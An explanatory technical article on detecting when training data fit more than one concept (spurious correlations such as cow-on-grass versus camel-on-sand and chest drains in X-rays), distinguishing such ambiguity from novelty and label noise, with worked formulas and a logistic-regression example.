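# Detecting when training data fit more than one concept, and telling this apart from unfamiliar inputs

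## The problem: training data that more than one concept explains

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label. Developers usually make one by giving a neural network many correctly labeled pictures and adjusting the network's internal numbers (its weights) until it gets few of them wrong. Suppose every picture shows either a cow on grass, labeled "cow", or a camel on sand, labeled "camel", and the trained classifier gets all of them right. What label should it return for a picture of a cow on sand?

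A rule that goes by the animal fits every training picture, and so does a rule that goes by the ground. On the new picture, the first rule gives "cow" and the second gives "camel". "Cow" looks obviously right to an English speaker only because they know what the label means. The network gets only a 0 or a 1 as the label, and someone who wanted to sort holiday photographs by terrain could have put together exactly the same training set.

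A *concept* is a rule that assigns labels to inputs, such as "is a cow" or "has a grass background". It is a *candidate concept* if it fits the labeled training data and might be the one the developers intended. *Concept ambiguity* exists when two or more candidates label some later inputs differently, such as a picture of a cow on sand. Detecting it means finding out that more than one answer is possible and that nobody has chosen between them, ideally before anything important depends on the answer. This is a less ambitious goal than making the classifier choose well.

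The example is based on real photographs. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows what a commercial image-recognition service returned for three pictures of cows. For a cow in a pasture, it returned "Cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one at the seaside, its top five labels included "Water" and "Beach" but no animal, and for the third picture they included "Mammal" but not "Cow". In the paper's main experiment, on pictures from wildlife cameras, a classifier mislabeled 19% of animal images from camera locations it had trained on and 41% from new locations. That gap combines errors from backgrounds the classifier had wrongly learned to rely on with errors from backgrounds that were unfamiliar to it, and a detector of concept ambiguity has to separate the two.

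*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) added camels to the cow example, in a thought experiment where most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) used a stricter version, in which the animal and the background each predict every training label, so no labeled example can show whether the right rule is to classify by animal or by background.

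### Why low error does not pick out a concept

For each picture, the network produces a probability for each label, and a loss function turns these probabilities into a penalty, the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 0.11 for nine tenths and nearly zero close to certainty. An optimizer then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average loss. The developers' intention affects training only through the labels. So, as Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, two features that lower the loss by the same amount are equally good for the purposes of training.

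The usual safeguard, testing on labeled pictures held back from training, doesn't help here because those pictures also show cows on grass and camels on sand. Problems arise when there is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the labeled data (the *source data*) and the data the classifier is used on (the *target data*), which are normally unlabeled. Grass has a *spurious correlation* with the label "cow" because the two go together in the source data for reasons unrelated to what makes an animal a cow. The correlation is *complete* if the unintended feature predicts every training label, and *incomplete* if some labeled examples are exceptions.

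The general form of this problem is called *underspecification*, a term that D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) brought into wide use in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. For example, x + y = 10 has infinitely many solutions, including (5, 5) and (2, 8), and the equation gives no reason to prefer one. To show that underspecification happens in practice, they retrained production-grade systems for images, language and health records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights. The resulting predictors did equally well on ordinary tests but performed differently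 on *stress tests*, which each probe one particular behavior.

In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) adapted a trained image classifier to unlabeled, blurred pictures by pushing its predictions toward higher confidence. Across five runs with different seeds, the objective ended between 0.241 and 0.249 (lower is better), but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, and the run with the best objective value had the second-worst accuracy. A good score can therefore leave much about a model undetermined. The spread is weak evidence about ordinary training, though, because raising confidence on unlabeled pictures constrains a model much less than fitting labels does.

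### The chest drain

The coincidence in the cow example was invented, but medical practice produces a similar one in chest X-rays. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, happens when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a thin tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. Many images labeled "pneumothorax" therefore come from patients who already have a drain, and a classifier can label many of these correctly by looking for tubes.

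Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found this by having a radiologist review the mistakes of a network trained on a public set of 112,120 chest images. Cases without drains were very common among the ones it had missed. The radiologist then marked the drains in the test set and found them in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The paper measures performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The network's AUC was a respectable 0.87 overall, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and only 0.77 for cases without. Patients without a drain have not yet been treated, so missing their diagnosis can be fatal.

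Newer models still have this problem, though its size varies considerably. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models that learn from X-rays paired with text. Five of them, including MedCLIP, did better on patients with drains. When Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on top of MedCLIP's image encoder in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, the gap was only 0.840 against 0.812. However, some of their drain labels were wrong. An automatic detector had supplied the labels for patients without the disease, and three of the five images that the team checked by eye were labelled "no drain" but showed a drain.

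The effect is plainer when drain and disease conflict. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained a standard network on X-rays in which the two usually went together. Its AUC was 0.995 on test patients who had both or neither, but about 0.23 on patients who had only one. An AUC of 0.23 means that the network ranked healthy patients with a drain above diseased patients without one about three times in four. Adjusting its scores separately for patients with and without drains raised the second AUC to 0.73. So the network had also learned evidence of the disease, but the drain outweighed it in the original scores.

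The chest drain may not be a case of underspecification, although Lee and colleagues use it as their opening example. D'Amour and colleagues classify cases like this, where the input carries traces of a doctor's judgment, as *structural* failures. In a structural failure, the unintended feature carries information that the intended ones lack, so the predictor that scores best on the training distribution has to use it. Retraining with another seed would then produce the same defect, whereas retraining an underspecified pipeline produces different ones.

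Both descriptions can be right, for different data. In the hospital data, one in five pneumothorax cases has no drain, so "has a drain" does not fit all the labels and is not strictly a candidate. A network that cannot detect every collapsed lung still gains by using the drain as a clue, which is the structural case. Fel and colleagues removed the exceptions by selecting 576 X-rays with both disease and drain and 576 with neither. "Drain" and "disease" then agree on every training image, as in the cow and camel problem. They tested on 100 patients, 25 for each combination of disease and drain. In the worst combination, the classifier got 33.3% right after ordinary training and 56.0% after training on balanced data, a difference of about six patients. The low accuracy even with balanced data suggests that part of the difficulty was detecting the disease at all.

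### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

The idea of detecting this situation, rather than training around it, comes partly from AI safety. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote a series of posts on what he called *model splintering*. In a later post with Rebecca Gorman, he defined it as what happens when features and concepts that are valid in one model of the world break down in another. The remedy, *concept extrapolation*, is to extend the concept to the new model in a sensible way. One of his examples is energy before and after relativity. The two concepts are not identical, but physicists had little doubt about which new quantity to call energy.

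Training data often fit more than one concept. In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong described an AI system that gets its reward from pictures of people. The smiling people have the word "happy" written across them and the others have "sad". Nobody needs to specify whether the reward depends on the face or the caption as long as the two always match, but the distinction matters a great deal once the system can change the captions. Armstrong proposed that the system should at that point generate several candidates for what the reward might have meant, instead of continuing with one.

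He also noticed that it is hard to decide what counts as a candidate. For example, if each training picture shows either a handwritten zero above another zero or a one above another one, people see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But the upper left curve of the top zero would distinguish the classes just as well, and so would hundreds of other fragments. Which features are worth separating depends on which ones stop occurring together in later data. If unlabeled pictures show a zero above a one, then the top and bottom digits are the useful features.

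A reader of Armstrong's post with Gorman asked how the problem differed from underspecification, which seemed close to it. One difference is that Armstrong's term is broader, since it also covers cases where people have no settled view of what the concept should mean in the new setting, as with "flourishing" in a very strange future. Machine-learning researchers usually use "underspecification" for cases where a right answer exists but the data don't single it out. Work on that narrower problem went on in parallel, and Lee and colleagues were among the first to deliberately look for several predictors that fit the same data. Armstrong and Gorman connected the two lines of work when they co-authored a machine-learning paper on the subject.

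### The formal statement

That paper is Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. Let $x$ be an input, $y$ its label, and $C(x)$ the label that the intended concept gives it. Labeled examples come from a source distribution $p_S$, and unlabeled inputs from a target distribution $p_T$. The labels are assumed to follow the intended concept exactly on the source, so the correlation between $C(x)$ and $y$ there is 1. The trouble is that other concepts do the same. For a set of concepts $C_1, \ldots, C_F$, of which $C_1$ is the intended one, every pair satisfies

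$$\rho_{p_S}(C_i(x), C_j(x)) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \rho_{p_T}(C_i(x), C_j(x)) < 1,$$

where $\rho$ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation coefficient. For two-valued labels, a correlation of 1 means that the concepts never differ.

A set of 1,000 target pictures might consist of 450 cows on grass, 450 camels on sand, 50 cows on sand and 50 camels on grass. The last 100 are *cross-type inputs*, on which the animal rule and the ground rule give different labels. Their share of the target data, here 0.1, is the *mix rate*. Because each label is equally common under both rules, the correlation between the rules is 1 − 2 × 0.1, or 0.8. If the developers meant the animal, a classifier that has learned the ground is wrong on all 100 cross-type inputs but still has a seemingly good accuracy of 90%.

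Concept extrapolation, in this setting, means finding a classifier that reproduces $C_1$ on the target data. No amount of source data can guarantee this, so Daniels and colleagues first set an easier goal. They call it *diverse generalization*, and it means learning one classifier for each concept without knowing which concept is intended. The error to minimize is the sum of the classifiers' errors on the target data, each measured against the classifier's own concept. An animal classifier and a ground classifier would together have a total error of zero, whichever one the developers wanted.

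Lee and colleagues start from predictors instead of human concepts. They consider all predictors whose average source loss is at most some small number ε, and treat two of them as the same if they agree on every picture in the unlabeled target set. This cuts an unmanageable collection of functions down to a finite list of labelings. The list can still be longer than one expects. Even if a rule may look only at the animal and the ground, four rules fit the source data, not two:

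| Rule | Cow on sand | Camel on grass |
|---|---|---|
| Go by the animal | cow | camel |
| Go by the ground | camel | cow |
| "Cow" only if the animal is a cow and the ground is grass | camel | camel |
| "Cow" if the animal is a cow or the ground is grass | cow | cow |

Lee and colleagues write that one labeled picture of a cow in the desert is enough to determine which concept is meant. This is true if the only candidates are the concepts in the first two rows. If all four are possible, the label "cow" on that picture fits both the first and the last, and a labeled picture of a camel on grass is needed to decide between them.

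### The order of the work

Someone who has a trained classifier and a suspicious input can take the questions in this order, roughly from cheap to expensive.

1. **Rule out mere novelty.** An input can be rare or absent under the training distribution, and so lie where training examples are sparse, without being ambiguous. A badly blurred cow on grass is unfamiliar, but both rules call it a cow.
2. **Look for labeled counterexamples.** If the source data contain even a few cows on sand, the correlation is incomplete, and methods that give those examples more weight may be all that is necessary.
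3. **Collect unlabeled target data.** They have to include cross-type inputs. A thousand more cows on grass would leave the two rules exactly as hard to tell apart as before.
4. **Train candidates.** The aim is several predictors that all fit the source data and differ on the target data. DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, and ACE, that of Daniels and colleagues, are two ways of getting them.
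5. **Read the disagreement.** Two predictors can differ because they have learned two concepts or because one of them is making random mistakes. If the disputed pictures nearly all show cows on sand and camels on grass, the first is much more likely.
6. **Ask a person.** The choice between "animal" and "ground" depends on what the classifier is for, and the developers know that. The disputed pictures are the ones to show them.

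## Telling an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one

Researchers have developed many methods for flagging unfamiliar inputs, such as a picture of a cow on sand when a classifier's training pictures all show cows on grass. But an unfamiliar input need not be ambiguous, and these methods often miss ambiguous inputs.

An input is *novel* if it has low density under the source distribution, which means that the process behind the training data rarely or never produces anything like it, and *ambiguous* if two candidate concepts label it differently. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection*, the usual name for methods that try to flag inputs from a different distribution than the training data, is an attempt to detect novelty. For the classifier of cows and camels, the two properties combine like this:

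| | Candidates agree | Candidates disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Common in the source data** | cow on grass | (nothing) |
| **Rare or absent in the source data** | cartoon cow on grass | cow on sand; airplane |

The cartoon, like a badly blurred cow on grass, is unfamiliar, but the candidate rules give it the same label. The airplane is a stranger case because the animal rule could be "is a cow" or "is not a camel". These two versions match on every training picture but label the airplane differently. Choosing between them wouldn't help, since the airplane is neither a cow nor a camel.

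These inputs also call for different responses. A good classifier would label the cartoon "cow" and refuse to label the airplane. For the cow on sand, somebody has to say which concept the developers meant. Aligned AI, a company that Armstrong and Gorman co-founded, makes this point in a post about its HappyFaces benchmark, a set of face pictures with captions. A person's label for a merely unfamiliar picture gives information about that picture, but a label for an ambiguous one also gives information about the goal of the training.

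### Every ambiguous input is novel

The empty cell in the table follows from a short proof. Suppose that two concepts $C_1$ and $C_2$ agree on everything the source distribution can produce, and let $D$ be the set of inputs on which they differ. The source probability of $D$ is then zero:

$$p_S(D) = \sum_{x \in D} p_S(x) = 0.$$

A sum is enough because a digital picture has finitely many pixels, each with finitely many possible values. Probabilities are never negative, so the sum can be zero only if every term is zero. Each disputed input therefore has $p_S(x) = 0$. An ideal density test flags every input whose source probability is below some positive threshold, so it would flag all the disputed inputs.

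An unfamiliar input is not always ambiguous. The cartoon cow can also have a source probability of zero, and nobody disputes its label. Suppose that a set of 1,000 target pictures contains 100 cross-type pictures and 200 cartoons or badly blurred photographs with undisputed labels. The ideal test flags all 300, two thirds of which are unambiguous.

The proof also assumes that the concepts agree on the whole source distribution, but developers can check only a sample. Two concepts that disagree on one source picture in a thousand will still agree on all of 1,000 randomly drawn training pictures about 37% of the time (0.999^1000). The pictures they disagree on are rare but still part of the source distribution, so a density test with a lenient threshold could classify them as familiar.

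Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, draw a similar distinction for whole data sets. They call a change in distribution harmful if it may weaken a model's generalization. To detect one, they train several classifiers to agree on the training data and disagree on the test data, then measure how much they disagree. A switch from photographs to cartoons could be a very large shift and still be harmless by this standard.

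### Familiar parts in an unfamiliar combination

Nobody can look up $p_S(x)$ for a photograph, so a practical detector usually works with *features*, which are numbers that a trained network computes from the photograph. Which inputs the detector can flag depends on which features the network has kept.

Suppose a network reduces each picture to two numbers, one for the animal (1 for a cow, −1 for a camel) and one for the ground (1 for grass, −1 for sand). Training cows lie around (1, 1) and training camels around (−1, −1), with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each direction. A cow on sand lies at (1, −1), ten standard deviations from the center of either group, so any sensible distance-based detector flags it as unfamiliar. But a network that keeps only the ground number puts the same picture at −1, where the average camel is, so no detector that uses only that number can distinguish this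 cow from an average camel.

Real training sets make this kind of error more likely because each part of the picture is familiar. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a 2026 introduction to the subject, describes training sets as having "holes", regions of feature space that lack examples, such as missing breeds in a set of cats and dogs. A cow on sand lies in such a hole, even though the training set contains many pictures of cows and many of sand.

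Factory inspection has a version of the same problem. Standard detectors are built to find scratches, cracks and dirt, and they do very well on the older benchmarks. They struggle with *logical anomalies*, which break a rule about which parts belong together, as when a tray that should hold a screw and a nut holds two screws. *EviRef* (2026) traces this difficulty to the detectors' shared premise that an anomaly changes how some local region looks, which doesn't hold here because each screw looks normal. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) also notes that general-purpose detectors struggle with these cases.

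A detector can miss an unfamiliar object in an ordinary photograph when the background is familiar. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained networks on Waterbirds, a set of pictures that combine land birds and water birds with backgrounds of land or water. They then tested the networks on landscapes without either kind of bird, setting the detector's threshold so that 95% of normal inputs passed. With a popular confidence-based score, 60% of the landscapes passed when bird and background were uncorrelated in training, and 74% passed when they matched nine times in ten. This increase is hardly larger than the standard deviation between runs (about 12 points), so it is weak evidence about the effect of the correlation. The difference between landscapes and other kinds of unfamiliar picture is much clearer. At a correlation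 of 0.7, a distance-based score let through 69% of the landscapes but under 1% of pictures such as house numbers and indoor scenes.

A landscape without a bird differs from a bird on the wrong background, and *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both cases with a toy data set. A classifier that relies on the background can be very confident about a new object in a familiar setting, and less confident about a known object in a setting that usually goes with another class. A cow on sand might therefore be flagged for low confidence if the network uses both the animal and the ground and they suggest different classes. If the network uses only the ground, there is no conflict to lower its confidence.

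One remedy is to check combinations directly. Dai, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, give the example of a dog and a shark in the ocean, where only dogs are a training class. An ordinary network focused on the dog and gave a confidence of 52.9%. Their method splits the picture into regions, classifies each one and compares the set of class names with the sets that occurred in training. This lowered the confidence to 20.8%. In principle, the method could also flag the cow on sand, if the network labels a patch of sand "camel" and "cow" and "camel" never occurred together in training. But it could also flag a cow next to a tractor on grass, which both rules would still call a cow.

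### What OOD detectors measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the problem extends beyond misleading backgrounds. They mainly criticize the many detectors that look for signs of novelty in the features or outputs of a classifier trained only on the normal classes.

*Feature-based* detectors use the network's features, which are the numbers it computes just before its final layer. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the average of the nearest class, scaled by how widely the training data spread in each direction. *Logit-based* detectors use the final layer's raw class scores, called logits, or the probabilities computed from them. The simplest one flags an input if the highest probability is low. So feature-based methods detect unusual features and logit-based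 methods detect uncertainty about which known label to give, and neither property is the same as coming from a different distribution.

A network trained only to tell cats from dogs learns features that separate the two animals, but training doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes both from everything else. If it relies on pointed shapes to identify cats, it can label an airplane "cat" with high confidence, because an airplane may have many pointed shapes.

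Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a network trained on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified those three classes with 95% accuracy, and they then gave it pictures of dogs. Separating cats from airplanes and trucks had not required any feature that separates cats from dogs, and the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance distinguished dogs from the training classes with an AUC (usually written AUROC in papers on OOD detection) of 0.537, barely better than guessing. In another test, a small network that had been trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

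Larger networks keep more features, but a detector then has to use the ones that matter. For four networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar pictures themselves to pick the most informative directions in feature space. This raised the AUC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. The directions that worked best for one set of unfamiliar pictures made detection worse on others, so developers can't choose them in advance. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) found a similar gap between detection with and without examples of the unfamiliar inputs, this time for a detector that measures how a network responds to small disruptions. Across 19 settings, a simple classifier given labeled examples reached an AUC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without them matched it.

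Logit-based detectors did poorly in a test of 14 ImageNet networks on three sets of unfamiliar pictures. At the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, the highest-probability method missed 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones on average, and the other three methods each missed over 60%. Even with the largest network, pretrained on internet-scale data, the highest-probability method missed between 45% and 56%. The detectors also often mistook normal images for unfamiliar ones. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects and so have several defensible labels, and the networks were unsure about them. Uncertainty separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUC of only about 0.6.

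The usual fixes also have drawbacks. Training a network to be uncertain on outliers improved detection in most tests, but it reduced accuracy by over 10% on altered pictures of the known classes, like the cartoon cows in the table. Adding a "none of the above" class worked only when the outliers in training resembled later ones. Li and colleagues conclude that developers should first decide whether they want a model to cope with a shift or flag it.

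Their title makes these detectors sound worse than they are in practice, where they usually do much better than guessing. *CORE* (2026), which combines a confidence score with a part of the features that doesn't affect confidence, reports an average AUC of 84.9% over five settings, the highest of the methods it compares. Some of the worst published figures may also result from mistakes in the tests. Balachandran traced an AUC of 0.326, far worse than guessing, to a supposedly unfamiliar class that was in the training data. Removing the class from training and refitting the model raised the AUC to 0.911.

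A better novelty score would solve only part of the problem of concept ambiguity. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared the scores that several detectors gave to different kinds of unfamiliar input. The scores separated familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones well, but they overlapped heavily between the different kinds of unfamiliar ones, and predicting the kind of shift from the score was much less accurate. A high score for a cow on sand would therefore be hard to distinguish from a high score for a cartoon.

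### Ambiguous according to which candidates?

Whether an input is ambiguous or unfamiliar depends on more than the input itself. Unfamiliarity depends on how finely one describes the data. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the pictures show dogs and all breeds of a species are equally common, each dog breed makes up 1/2,000 of the data and each cat breed 1/20. A model of breed frequencies would then give any dog a probability 100 times lower than any cat, which doesn't help someone who wants to detect animals that are neither.

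Whether an input is ambiguous depends on the list of candidate rules. The cartoon cow counts as unambiguous only because the list leaves out the rule "a photograph of a cow", which fits the training data just as well. If every possible labeling were allowed, some pair of rules would disagree about any unseen input, so every unseen input would count as ambiguous and the term would no longer be useful. *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (2026) flags inputs where equally accurate models disagree or where small permissible changes to the input alter the prediction. It acknowledges that its scores identify predictions a particular class of models can't make reliably, not absolute properties of the data.

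A detector needs a list of candidate concepts that is short enough to be informative and long enough to include the intended one. The classifier can be useful before the list shrinks to one concept. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) points out that someone learning a visual concept from a few examples can classify a new picture as soon as all the remaining hypotheses agree on its label. For example, someone who doesn't know whether "cow" refers to the animal or the grass can still label a picture of a cow on grass.

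### Label noise and the entropy decomposition

A third reason for uncertainty is easy to confuse with the other two. A photograph of an animal might be taken in thick fog, from so far away that half of all careful observers say "cow" and half say "camel". Everyone means the same thing by "cow", and the training set may contain many foggy pictures, but this picture doesn't contain enough information to tell which animal it is. This is *label noise*, and the uncertainty it causes is called *aleatoric*.

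The terms used in the older literature can mislead here. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys models that can decline to answer, and distinguishes "novelty rejection" from "ambiguity rejection". But its "ambiguity" covers inputs whose labels are inherently unpredictable and relationships too complicated for the chosen type of model, and a cow on sand need not involve either problem.

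If several plausible predictors are available, a standard formula separates noise from disagreement. It uses entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For two labels with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

It is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. Let $p_k$ be the probability that predictor $k$ gives to "cow", and let $\bar p$ be the average over $K$ predictors. Then

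$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within each predictor. The remainder, $I$, is the *mutual information* between the choice of predictor and the label, or how much one would learn about the label, on average, by finding out which predictor is right. It measures *epistemic uncertainty*, the uncertainty about which predictor is correct.

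For two predictors that give "cow" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the average is 0.5, so the total is 1 bit. Each predictor alone has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, which leaves 0.92 bits of mutual information. If both say 0.5, the total is again 1 bit, but none of it is disagreement:

| Probabilities of "cow" | Total (bits) | Within predictors | Between predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
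| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The first row is the result we hope for with a cow on sand, and the second fits the animal in the fog. A detector that uses only the confidence of the averaged prediction gives these two rows the same score. In the third row, the predictors choose different labels with low confidence, and the mutual information is low. In the last row, they agree with high confidence, which they might also do for an airplane.

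### A test on faces

Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, tested how well this separation works on real pictures. They used pictures of faces, each with ten people's votes on the emotion shown, so the spread of the votes measures label noise independently of any model. They created unfamiliar inputs by altering the pictures, such as by blurring them, adding noise or covering part of the face. They trained five copies of a large pretrained image network with different random seeds and calculated both terms from the five predictions.

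Uncertainty within predictors had an AUC of 0.897 for identifying the faces that people disagreed about, and disagreement between predictors did almost as well (0.861). Disagreement between predictors was slightly better at detecting corrupted pictures (0.599 versus 0.587). Both measures rose as the pictures got worse. Disagreement worked better on the most severe corruptions (0.699) and on pictures that weren't faces (0.754). It was close to guessing on faces from a different data set (0.538). Inoshita and Ueno see this as desirable because the change was mild, but the networks' accuracy fell from about 86% to 71% on those faces.

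They then used the two terms to sort pictures. If the predictors disagreed too much, the system rejected the picture. If they agreed but were each uncertain, it reported the emotion as ambiguous. Otherwise, it gave a single label. With thresholds that rejected 70% of the corrupted pictures, the system kept 18.0% of the clean faces that people found ambiguous and wrongly rejected the other 82%. Using a single network's confidence instead kept 9.8%.

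The formula is exact, but its two terms are only loosely connected to the causes people would like them to represent. The study also leaves out concept ambiguity. Its "ambiguous" faces are cases of label noise, and it treats disagreement between predictors as a sign of an unfamiliar picture. A cow on sand could produce the same disagreement as a badly blurred cow, so a high $I$ alone can't show which of the two a detector has found.

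### Why more data of the same kind doesn't help

Li and colleagues also object to using epistemic uncertainty for OOD detection because it disappears with enough training data. As data accumulate, fewer predictors remain plausible, until in the limit there is only one. There is then no disagreement about any input, even an unfamiliar one, so they argue that epistemic uncertainty doesn't measure novelty. They illustrated this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks that kept track of a range of plausible final layers. As the training set grew, the range narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single classifier.

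The argument is sound for novelty, but it assumes that more data will distinguish between the predictors. With a complete spurious correlation, they don't. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the animal rule and the ground rule after $n$ labeled source pictures:

$$\frac{P(\text{animal} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{ground} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{animal})}{P(\text{ground})} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{animal})}{p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{ground})}.$$

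The two rules predict the same label on every source picture, so if they are equally confident, each factor in the product is 1 and the odds don't change. If the odds started out even, and the rules give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 that a picture of a cow on sand is labeled "cow", the mutual information for that picture stays at 0.92 bits however many source pictures are added. If labels are right 95% of the time, a single labeled picture of a cow on sand multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19, in favor of the rule that predicted its label.

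Statisticians call this *partial identification*. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) describes the general result, in which the data narrow the answer down to a region and the prior (whatever one assumed beforehand) determines everything within it. The data therefore can't correct a bad prior within that region. If the prior gives the ground rule a probability of 99%, perhaps because grass is easier to recognize than cows, the mutual information for a cow on sand is only about 0.06 bits, and more data of the same kind won't change that.

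Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) prove a version of this for neural networks in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. If the training inputs never vary along some direction, then under standard assumptions about the prior, the data do not change the uncertainty about the first-layer weights along that direction. Their theorem is about pixel values, but a small example shows the same idea for concepts. Let a predictor's score for "cow" be $w_a a + w_g g$, where $a$ is 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and $g$ is 1 for grass and −1 for sand. On the source data $a$ and $g$ are always equal, so only the sum of the weights affects the score. The pairs (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2) all give a cow on grass a score of 4. A cow on sand scores $w_a - w_g$, which is 4, −4 and 0 for the same three pairs, and more source data would not constrain this difference.

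Averaging all these possibilities into a single prediction can reduce accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues tested an averaged network that was more accurate than an ordinarily trained one on clean pictures, but on heavily pixelated pictures it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the ordinary one. A detector of concept ambiguity doesn't need to average, because it relies on differences between the individual predictors. But ordinary training tends to produce similar predictors, even from different seeds.

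## Why an ordinarily trained model gives no warning

Logistic regression, the simplest relative of a neural network, shows why separately trained predictors end up alike. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score $s$, which the formula $1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns into a probability of "cow". A score of 0 means 50%, 5 means 99.3%, and −5 means 0.7%.

Suppose the classifier gets two numbers for each picture. The first is 3 for grass and −3 for sand, and the second is 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The ground's number is larger in magnitude because the ground fills more of the picture. The training set contains only cows on grass, (3, 1), and camels on sand, (−3, −1).

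### Every step goes the same way

Gradient descent starts from some initial weights $w$ and changes them in small steps that lower the loss. For a picture with features $x$ and label $y$ (1 for "cow", −1 for "camel"), a step adds

$$\eta \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{\,y\,(w\cdot x)}} \cdot y\,x$$

to the weights. Here $w \cdot x$ is the score, $\eta$ is the *learning rate*, which sets the size of the steps, and the fraction is the probability that the classifier currently gives to the wrong label. The last factor, $yx$, is (3, 1) for a cow on grass. It is also (3, 1) for a camel on sand, because the minus signs cancel. So every step changes the ground weight three times as much as the animal weight.

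With initial weights of zero and a learning rate of 0.1, the weights are (0.15, 0.05) after one step and (0.26, 0.09) after two. After about 150 steps they reach (1.5, 0.5), which gives these results:

| Picture | Features | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | (3, 1) | 4.5 + 0.5 = 5 | cow, 99.3% |
| Camel on sand | (−3, −1) | −4.5 − 0.5 = −5 | camel, 99.3% |
| Cow on sand | (−3, 1) | −4.5 + 0.5 = −4 | camel, 98.2% |
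| Camel on grass | (3, −1) | 4.5 − 0.5 = 4 | cow, 98.2% |

The classifier now relies on the ground, and the only sign of the conflict is a drop in confidence of about one percentage point. More training shrinks this drop, because the loss keeps falling as the weights grow. After 10,000 steps, the confidence is 99.99% for the cow on grass and 99.94% for the cow on sand.

The weights (0, 5) would fit the training pictures equally well and label the cow on sand correctly, but gradient descent starting from zero never reaches them. The model's confidence would reveal the conflict if the two features were almost equally large. If their sizes were 1.1 and 1, and a cow on grass still scored 5, the model would label the cow on sand a camel with only 62% confidence.

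### Why a new random start changes so little

Training again from different initial weights may not find the animal rule. Training changes only the part of the weights that lies along the direction (3, 1) and leaves the part at right angles to it as it started. For example, a classifier that starts at (−0.1, 0.2) has weights of (1.43, 0.71) when its score on a cow on grass reaches 5. It still labels the cow on sand "camel", with 97.3% confidence.

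If the initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, the leftover part typically shifts the score of the cow on sand by about 0.2, but changing the label would take a shift of 4. Initial weights of (−0.7, 2.1) would be just enough, but they already favor the animal heavily. With longer training, the weights along (3, 1) keep growing, so the leftover part matters less.

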